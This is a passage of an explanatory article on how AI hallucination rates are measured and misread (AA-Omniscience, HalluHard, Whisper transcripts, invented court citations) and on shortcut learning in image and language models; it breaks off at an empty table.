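In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the original version of AA-Omniscience, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

The 86% is the share of false answers among the questions GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of 43%). That puts its net score at about 20. It got more facts right than any rival, but it rarely declined to answer when it lacked a fact, giving a partial answer or none on only about 6% of the questions.

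The guesser in the river exam is a more extreme case. It never abstained, so its rate under this formula is 100%.

The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Its rate is 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and still gets 25 wrong, but its rate rises to 25/30, or 83%.

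A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a hallucination rate of 0%. No model in the original test came close to declining that often, and the highest refusal rate was 58%. But Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest hallucination rate at 26%, answered only 16% of questions correctly. Its hallucination rate works out to about 22% of all questions answered wrongly, which is more than it answered correctly.

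The net score handles refusals better, though not perfectly. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero. The leader now scores 54, so a zero would no longer look impressive. But a model that always refused would still get the full 5% of the company's Intelligence Index given for not hallucinating, and none of the 10% given for accuracy.

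One safeguard is to compare rates only among reasonably accurate models, as Voss does by including only those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A better safeguard is to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### HalluHard: checking claims and citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on how people often use chatbots, asking for explanations several paragraphs long and then asking follow-up questions. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up, so the model under test answers three times. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

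In law, research and medicine, the evaluators check claims one at a time:

1. A language model picks out claims that come with a citation.
2. The judging system searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. It opens the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and selects the relevant passages.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described and, separately, whether that source supports the claim.

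A claim counts as hallucinated if the source it cites does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA and claimed that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the paper requires reference answers that do not change over time. An evaluator who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these three domains and drew five claims at random from each response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per domain. For coding, the judge instead reads the whole response, because a function that looks invented may have been defined earlier in it. The judge flags the response if it installs or imports nonexistent software or calls a nonexistent function.

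These are the hallucination rates for two of the strongest models in the study:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
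| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average combines three shares of claims with one share of whole responses, so Opus 4.5's 30% is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses. Averaging only the three domains with claim-by-claim checks gives Opus 4.5 a hallucination rate of about 71% without search and 31% with it. Search helped a great deal with research and medical questions. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at coding with search.

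The two checks give quite different results on research questions. For Opus 4.5, search cut references that failed the check from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and content that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, unsupported content was therefore about four times as common as a bad reference. GPT-5.2 improved less. Its bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its unsupported content only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Checking that a cited paper exists therefore misses the more common error, which is that the paper doesn't support the claim.

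Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did in the study, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. This could be a sensible choice or a way of avoiding the harder literature.

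A true claim still counts as a failure if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so a rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the claims were untrue. A model without search has to cite from memory. Naboulsi found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models, so the instruction to cite probably raises these rates. The rates are most relevant to people who need sources, such as lawyers and researchers.

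In the domains that require citations, hallucination rates also tended to rise as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, which suggests that the models were building on their own mistakes. In coding, rates tended to fall, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Models that reasoned more also tended to write longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

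The HalluHard study, published in February 2026, tested the best systems of the time. Newer models have since replaced them and may do considerably better. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models, now has the second-highest net score on AA-Omniscience.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Since 2023, Vectara, which sells software for searching a company's documents and answering questions from them, has run a public leaderboard of how often models write summaries that don't match the source text. Each model summarises a set of articles. A detection program called HHEM compares every summary with its article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the program flags.

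Vectara has since replaced the original articles with a larger, harder set meant to challenge the strongest models. DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard* reports that the current set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and lists May 2026 as the latest update. The longer articles are closer to contracts and reports than short news items would be.

Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Outsiders can download an older version of the detector, but it may not give the same results as the one used for the leaderboard.

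A summarization test has a clear reference, since everything the model needs is in the article. It measures faithfulness to the article, not factuality, so a summary that repeats an error in the article passes.

Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model may be able to identify what the article contains and still add a fact from elsewhere because it did not follow the instruction to use only the article. The reader gets a summary that misreports the article either way, but a developer would fix a failure to follow instructions differently from a misreading of the article.

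### When the grader is wrong

Benchmarks rely on automatic graders, which also make mistakes, because reading thousands of responses by hand is slow. For HalluHard, two postgraduates needed about ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims.

Fan and colleagues compared their judge with those two annotators on ten responses about research papers. The judge matched the humans' agreed verdict 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support decisions, so some of the claims were hard to judge. Opening the full text helps the judge outperform SAFE, an older method that reads only the short extracts shown in search results and matched the humans 81.8% of the time.

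If all those differences ran in the same direction, a measured rate of 30% could correspond to a human-judged rate of about 18% or 42%. In practice, mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. But the check covered only one domain and too few claims to measure the judge's reliability precisely.

Short answers are easier to grade, but the grading instructions can still produce odd results. Under the original AA-Omniscience grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. The answer "1.5" is incorrect for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0, even though the instructions describe that answer as "correct but incomplete". Only incorrect answers count as hallucinations, so a decision like this one changes the hallucination rate.

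Grading errors matter most for the models with the lowest hallucination rates. If a model gets 48 of 100 questions right and 2 wrong, and declines 50, its rate under the AA-Omniscience formula is 2/52, or 3.8%. If the grader marks one of the right answers wrong, the rate rises to 3/53, or 5.7%. The same mistake would raise Fable 5.1's rate by about one percentage point.

Errors in the reference answers have a similar effect. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, so a model that answered every question correctly could be scored at 97%. The other 3% of its answers would be marked wrong, and because it never abstained, the AA-Omniscience formula would give it a hallucination rate of 100%.

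Vectara's own researchers acknowledge limitations in current detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents an alternative called FaithJudge, in which a language model judges answers using examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers.) The paper reports that FaithJudge improves substantially on earlier automatic methods. But a judge that uses past examples may be less reliable on new kinds of mistake.

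### What never enters the count

HalluHard counts only claims that have a citation and that its judge can check. If a model writes a false sentence without a source, the judge does not check it. This makes the test fairer, since nobody can say whether an uncheckable claim is a hallucination, but the rate covers only part of each response. Fan and colleagues also left out Gemini with web search entirely, because their judge could not open the links it returned.

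A test that checks only what a model wrote also misses omissions. Suppose a medical guideline recommends a drug for most adults but warns against it in pregnancy. A summary that reports the recommendation and drops the warning contains no false claim, so a detector that looks for unsupported content would pass it, even though the omission could do more harm than a wrong publication date. A model that copied only the first sentence of every article would also get a near-perfect score for faithfulness.

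Evaluators can catch omissions by listing what a good answer must contain. Artificial Analysis does this with a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, which has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges mark each piece of work against a list of criteria, and a further check compares the work with the task's source documents. Artificial Analysis says that work containing a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. The method catches only the omissions that the list's writers thought of, and extending it takes a lot of work because someone has to write a new list for each task.

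### Choosing the questions and the settings

The choice of questions probably affects a measured hallucination rate more than anything else. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 family can reach a rate of about 1% without web search on LongFact, an older benchmark that checks claims in long answers. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without search averaged 71.8%. LongFact asks about topics that the web covers well and doesn't require a source for each claim, while half of the material for HalluHard's research questions comes from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Both figures are valid for their own benchmarks, but neither is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5.

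AA-Omniscience has a similar bias, because its makers selected questions that are hard for current models. The questions are in English, and many of their sources are from the United States and Britain. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might give OpenAI's models an advantage.

Leaked questions could also distort the scores, but there is little sign of this so far. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and keeps the rest private. When it compared 86 models on the two sets in October 2026, their average net scores differed by only 0.2 points.

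Questions about things that don't exist can make models look more cautious than they are. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. A model may recognise a real but obscure item without having seen enough about it to answer correctly, much like Claude 3.5 Haiku with Karpathy's papers. A benchmark that used only invented names would miss many of the resulting errors.

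Finally, a model's hallucination rate can vary with its reasoning setting, and companies choose which results to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that the system card, the technical document published with the model, doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. If a company reports its best accuracy from one setting and its best hallucination rate from another, users can't get both results at once.

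## Rare and severe failures that an average hides

Deducting points for wrong answers discourages guessing, but the score is still an average. Two models can have the same average even if one makes scattered, harmless mistakes and the other regularly fails one group of people or occasionally invents something dangerous.

### Errors that cluster

Suppose a model reads 10,000 medical scans. Most show a common form of a disease, and 200 show a rare form.

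| Group | Cases | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common form | 9,800 | 9,702 | 98 | 99% |
| Rare form | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,782 | 218 | 97.8% |

The rare form makes up 2% of the cases and 55% of the errors. The model is 97.8% accurate overall, but a patient with the rare form has a 60% chance of a wrong reading. Penalizing errors doesn't reveal this, because the net score would still be 95.6 if the 218 errors were spread evenly. A model that got 97% right in both groups would rank lower on both accuracy and net score, although it would misread only six of the rare cases.

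A small test may miss the problem even if the evaluator looks for it. A random sample of 500 scans would include about ten of the rare form. If the model got four of those right, its true accuracy on the rare form could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Medical imaging researchers call this problem "hidden stratification". It arises because one label often covers several kinds of case, as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), measured the effect in three ways: by labelling the subgroups more fully, by inspecting a model's errors for patterns, and by having an algorithm group similar cases without labels. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

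Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, and that the records available to developers don't always identify the groups that matter. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why such groups are hard to find. Auditors usually split test cases by recorded attributes, so they miss failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image itself. Programs that flag unusual images catch obvious outliers but can miss subtle differences in how the image was taken. Auditors can also look for clusters of errors in the model's internal representation of the images. But training pushes a network to ignore details that don't help predict the label, so the representation may have lost the difference the auditor needs.

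In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial speech recognition services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and with a control group. They used the standard measure, word error rate, which is the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. The error rates are averages across the six services.

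| Speakers | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Control group | 7% |
| Fluent aphasia | 13% |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 21% |
| Global aphasia, the most severe non-fluent type | 31% |

The ranking of the services also depended on the speaker. OpenAI's Whisper came third of six for people with anomic aphasia, a mild type, and last for those with global aphasia. Only 12 participants had global aphasia, and the transcripts date from October 2023, so we can't infer from them how today's products rank. But the results show that someone who picked a service from an overall leaderboard could get the worst one for their speech.

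### Errors that do more harm than others

Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, whether it is a mishearing that readers can correct, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", or part of an invented sentence.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, searched for such sentences in Whisper's transcripts. They ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through the service twice, in April and May 2023. A program picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4% of the total.

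The two runs produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations, and the researchers classed 38% of them as harmful. The harmful ones added violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, imitated a broadcaster, or pointed to a website. In one recording, the speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper's transcript adds a passage in which he kills a number of people.

Errors like this barely affect word error rate, the standard score. If Whisper had added ten invented words to each of the 187 recordings, which contain roughly 190,000 spoken words in total, its word error rate would have risen by about one percentage point, the same as if it had mistranscribed one more word in every hundred.

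The severe errors were also more common in recordings of people with aphasia. Koenecke and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.7% of these recordings and 1.2% of those from the control group. One likely reason is that people with aphasia pause more, and longer stretches without speech were associated with more hallucinations. Mei and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Koenecke's and used the same archive of interviews, later confirmed 56 hallucinations in another set of Whisper transcripts. Recordings of people with aphasia made up about 70% of that set and accounted for 53 of the 56 hallucinations.

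By December 2023, Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the original 187 recordings. Some recordings would have had no hallucinations on a new run by chance, but far too few to explain the drop, so Whisper had probably improved. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through five competing services and found no hallucinations, so they called the problem specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had selected recordings on which it failed. However, Mei and colleagues also found no hallucinations in the competing services.

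Newer systems from other companies do invent text, at least when nobody is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files containing only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%, compared with 4.5% for the paper's proposed system. The researchers who proposed that system also assembled the noise files, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage.

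A leaderboard based on word error rate can't show this failure or any reduction in it, because the formula divides by the number of spoken words, which here is zero. Evaluators instead count how often a system writes anything. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3, a later version, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same version on a different test set. They reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a slight loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech.

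Medical images have the same problem. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams submitted software that fills in the measurements a shortened MRI scan leaves out, and the organisers compared the resulting images with full scans. They measured similarity automatically with SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and averages the scores. Radiologists separately ranked the leading entries on how well they showed signs of disease.

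*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) reports that some images with high SSIM scores contained hallucinated features. The organisers concluded that the danger was greater at higher accelerations, and some radiologists commented that images made from an eighth of the usual measurements might not be acceptable in a clinic. Averaging over the whole image helps explain the high scores. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a false structure ten pixels across covers about 0.1% of the area, so even a complete mismatch there would hardly change the score, though a radiologist might mistake the structure for a lesion. The software used in the challenge is now out of date, but an average over pixels still has this weakness.

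### One false claim in a long document

If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a text with 50 claims has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one false claim.

Errors are probably not independent, though. A model that knows little about a subject will probably get several claims about it wrong, and one mistake can lead to another, as Fan and colleagues saw when models reused bad references from their own earlier answers. Suppose a model writes 100 texts of 50 claims each, and 50 of the 5,000 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 1% however the false claims are distributed, but the number of texts containing one could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

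| Distribution of the 50 false claims | Texts with at least one |
| --- | --- |
| No more than one in any text | 50 |
| Independent | About 39 |
| Five in each of ten texts | 10 |
| All in one text | 1 |

The 39% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. An evaluator who wants to know how many documents contain an error has to check whole documents.

Harvey's legal benchmark scores whole documents, and the work passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), one of two independent versions of the benchmark. The model met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, about 35 per task would produce that gap.

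Lower on the same list, Muse Ember met slightly fewer criteria than Qwen 4 Max (95.6% against 95.7%) but completed more tasks (25.0% against 21.3%), so its failures seem concentrated in fewer documents. With only 120 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

Version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' edition of the benchmark, which Harvey helped to build, gives no credit to work with a material hallucination. The test that Vals AI runs doesn't have this rule. The highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* is 13.1%, for Muse Wonder Full. That score can't be compared with Argon's 27.1% to measure how much hallucinations lower scores, because the two versions use different software and different judges. It also can't be compared with the 14.2% that Claude Fable 5 scored before the rule existed, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026).

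The rule suits legal work, where one invented precedent can ruin a brief. But it relies heavily on the judges, because a hallucination fails the whole task only if they consider it material.

### Answers that change from day to day

Suppose two models each average 90% on ten questions. One always gets the same question wrong, while the other has a one in ten chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked. The second model's developer could ask it one of the questions every day for a week and still have a 48% chance of seeing only correct answers. The first model's error is easier to find and warn people about, but a user who asks again will get the same wrong answer.

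For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for such changes by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. People marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

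Many of the answers were accurate. The charity found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other weaknesses recurred, such as presenting outdated information as current. Several models also gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer could be right for most of the population but wrong for everyone in Scotland, so the errors would be concentrated there.

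Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots change their answers in general. Outsiders also can't easily tell why an answer changed. The model may have drawn different words at random, its search tool may have found a new page, or the company may have updated the system. But a benchmark run on a single day can't detect the change.

Differences between runs can also help expose hallucinations. When Whisper transcribed a speaker saying "pick the bread and peanut butter", the April transcript added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one about dipping something in egg wash. The setting that controls randomness was at zero both times. Koenecke and colleagues searched for hallucinations by looking for such differences, much as the consistency check in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment compares two answers. They acknowledge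 that this method misses any hallucination that is the same in both runs, so their 1.4% is probably too low.

### Invented citations in court

Court records offer some evidence of which errors get past the people who use a model's output, which benchmarks can't show. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve invented cases, false quotations or real cases that don't support the argument they are cited for.

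In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on legal authorities that don't exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge in that case as having used AI.

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 8 May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
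| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The first count comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which also reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The latest count comes from Vaquill (2026), a vendor that checked the database on 12 October and found that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States.

None of these counts is a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The counts are also incomplete, because an invented citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it and Charlotin learns of the decision. He counts cases, so a filing with nine invented precedents counts the same as a filing with a single false quotation. He also includes a few decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used, and describes including them as a judgement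 call.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. The database grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October. Lawyers and litigants may have made the mistake at a constant rate. Alternatively, many more people may have used AI but checked its output more carefully, or courts may have grown tired of writing about the mistake.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Those rates apply to the questions the researchers chose. They aren't enough to predict how many false citations reach a judge, because that also depends on whether the lawyer reads the cases.

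### Whether a score supports the claim

A low word error rate is good evidence that a speech recogniser gets most words right on recordings like those in the test, but much weaker evidence that its transcripts are safe to put in a patient's medical record. The difference matters in practice. Mei and colleagues cite a news investigation that found a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor visits.

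This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use the term for tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models and distinguishes several parts of it. One is content validity, which requires the tasks to cover every important aspect of the thing being measured. A transcription test that contains no silence lacks content validity if it is used to claim that a system never invents speech. A test that includes too few speakers with severe aphasia also lacks content validity if it is used to claim that the system works for them.

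Another part is convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability should broadly agree. If several mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) pairs this with discriminant validity, which requires the scores to separate that ability from others. Hallucination benchmarks should therefore rank models in a similar order, although their rates can differ because some have harder questions. A hallucination measure that simply followed accuracy would fail the discriminant test and add no information. GPT-5.5 has both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that hallucination rates don't always follow accuracy.

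Agreement between tests can also mislead. The cue-reader in the river exam scored 80% without knowing anything about rivers. If the same people wrote a second exam and again put "only" in most of the "no" questions, the cue-reader would do well on that too, and the second score would appear to confirm the first.

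## What shortcut learning is

The cue-reader in the river exam did well until the examiner removed the word "only" from the questions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls rules like the cue-reader's shortcuts, and defines them as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. A decision rule here is any relationship between a model's inputs and its outputs, whether or not anyone could put it into words.

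### Nested sets of rules

To illustrate shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When location no longer matched the object, it did no better than chance, because it had learned where each object appeared instead of what it looked like.

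Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest contains every possible rule, and most of these don't fit the training data. Within it is the set of rules that do fit. Some of these overfit, meaning they fail on new examples of the same kind. A smaller set also passes an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, which is drawn at random from the same source as the training data. That set contains both the shortcuts and the intended rule, but only the intended rule still works after a distribution shift.

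| Rule for stars and moons | Fits the training pictures | Passes a test of the same kind | Works after a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "star" if any pixel is white | No | No | No |
| Look the picture up in a stored list | Yes | No | No |
| Count white pixels, since moons are smaller | Yes | Yes | Not if sizes change |
| Go by location | Yes | Yes | Not if locations change |
| Go by shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |

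A test that moves the objects would expose the location rule but not the pixel-counting rule. Passing one shifted test therefore rules out only shortcuts that rely on a cue the test changed.

### Why training prefers the easier cue

The training penalty depends only on how well the network predicts the labels. In the training pictures, location predicts the label as well as shape does, so the network learns whichever is easier for it.

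How easy a rule is to learn depends partly on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over a picture, could not have learned the location shortcut. It also depends on the training data, the penalty and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. With the usual penalty for classification, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual algorithms tend to produce simple functions.

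Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest possible solution. This claim is hard to test without a separate measure of ease, because otherwise "easiest" just means whichever solution the network learned. They also concede that researchers understand little about how the factors involved interact.

A larger dataset often contains the same shortcuts, because many of them come from real regularities. Suppose 95% of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The rule "grass means cow" then scores 95% on a random test set. A million more photographs of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but the overall score still wouldn't show that the rule gets every cow on sand wrong.

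### Rats, cows and chest X-rays

Animals also learn unintended cues. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. The story is a good illustration but weak evidence, because Geirhos and colleagues rely on an account from Nicholas Rawlins, who told it to one of them in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019.

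Cows on grass became a standard example in image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) for the finding that a network can seem to recognise cows well but fail when they appear somewhere unusual, such as a beach. A network can also make the reverse error and label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

A study of pneumonia detection shows in more detail how a shortcut can raise a score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on scans from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested each model on new scans from the same source as its training data and on scans from Indiana. The scores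 below are AUCs, also called AUROCs. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every scan with pneumonia ranked above every scan without it.

| Training scans | New scans from the same source | Scans from Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals appears to improve the model greatly when it is tested on a mixture of their scans, because the model can tell the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and only 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using the lungs, scores 0.861 on the mixture. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9%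 of the scans from these two sources. According to Geirhos and colleagues, one clue was a metal token that appeared on a particular hospital's scans.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model performed consistently at Indiana. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on new scans from those two hospitals but not on scans from Indiana.

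This experiment is stronger evidence than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because it changed only how useful the hospital was as a cue. Indiana's scans may differ from the others in many ways, and only 39 of them showed pneumonia. The pooled model also did no worse there than the models trained on one hospital, so pooling had made the test score misleading without making the model worse.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't fully remove the risk. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), points out that a hospital may use some scanners mainly for its sickest patients, so a model can learn to use the scanner as the cue.

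### Sentences judged without their premise

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. The SNLI instructions gave them the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three example hypotheses: animals are outdoors (definitely true), puppies are running to catch a stick (possibly true), and the pets are on a couch (definitely false).

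In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Workers had often made a false hypothesis by adding "no" or "nobody" and a true one by using a general word such as "animal". Longer hypotheses tended to be merely possible, as in the example in the workers' instructions, where the added detail about the stick makes the sentence uncertain.

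*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found the same weakness elsewhere. On six of the ten datasets it tested, a model that saw only the hypothesis significantly outperformed always giving the most common label. Researchers still use hypothesis-only models as a check, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

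A high score without the premise shows that a shortcut is available, but not that models given both sentences use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test questions into those their classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). One of the leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relied on the cues, although a model that used only the cues would have done far worse on the hard questions.

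McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three specific shortcuts. Each leads a model to accept a hypothesis because of how it resembles the premise:

- **All its words appear in the premise.** This fails for "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".
- **It repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise.** This fails for "The lawyer near the judge slept" and "The judge slept".
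- **It repeats a complete grammatical unit of the premise.** This fails for "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" and "The judge slept".

They built a test set called HANS with many examples where these rules give the wrong answer. Models trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, one of the best language models of the time, did very poorly on it.

### Removing the input that should matter

Withholding the premise from the classifier is an example of a more general test, in which an evaluator removes an input that should be necessary, keeps everything else the same and measures the remaining accuracy.

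*The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 Microsoft Research study by Gu, Fu and colleagues, applied this test to medical benchmarks. The multiple-choice questions came from the journals JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and each combined a short text with one or more medical images. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The table gives accuracy with the image and then without it.

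| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that need the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
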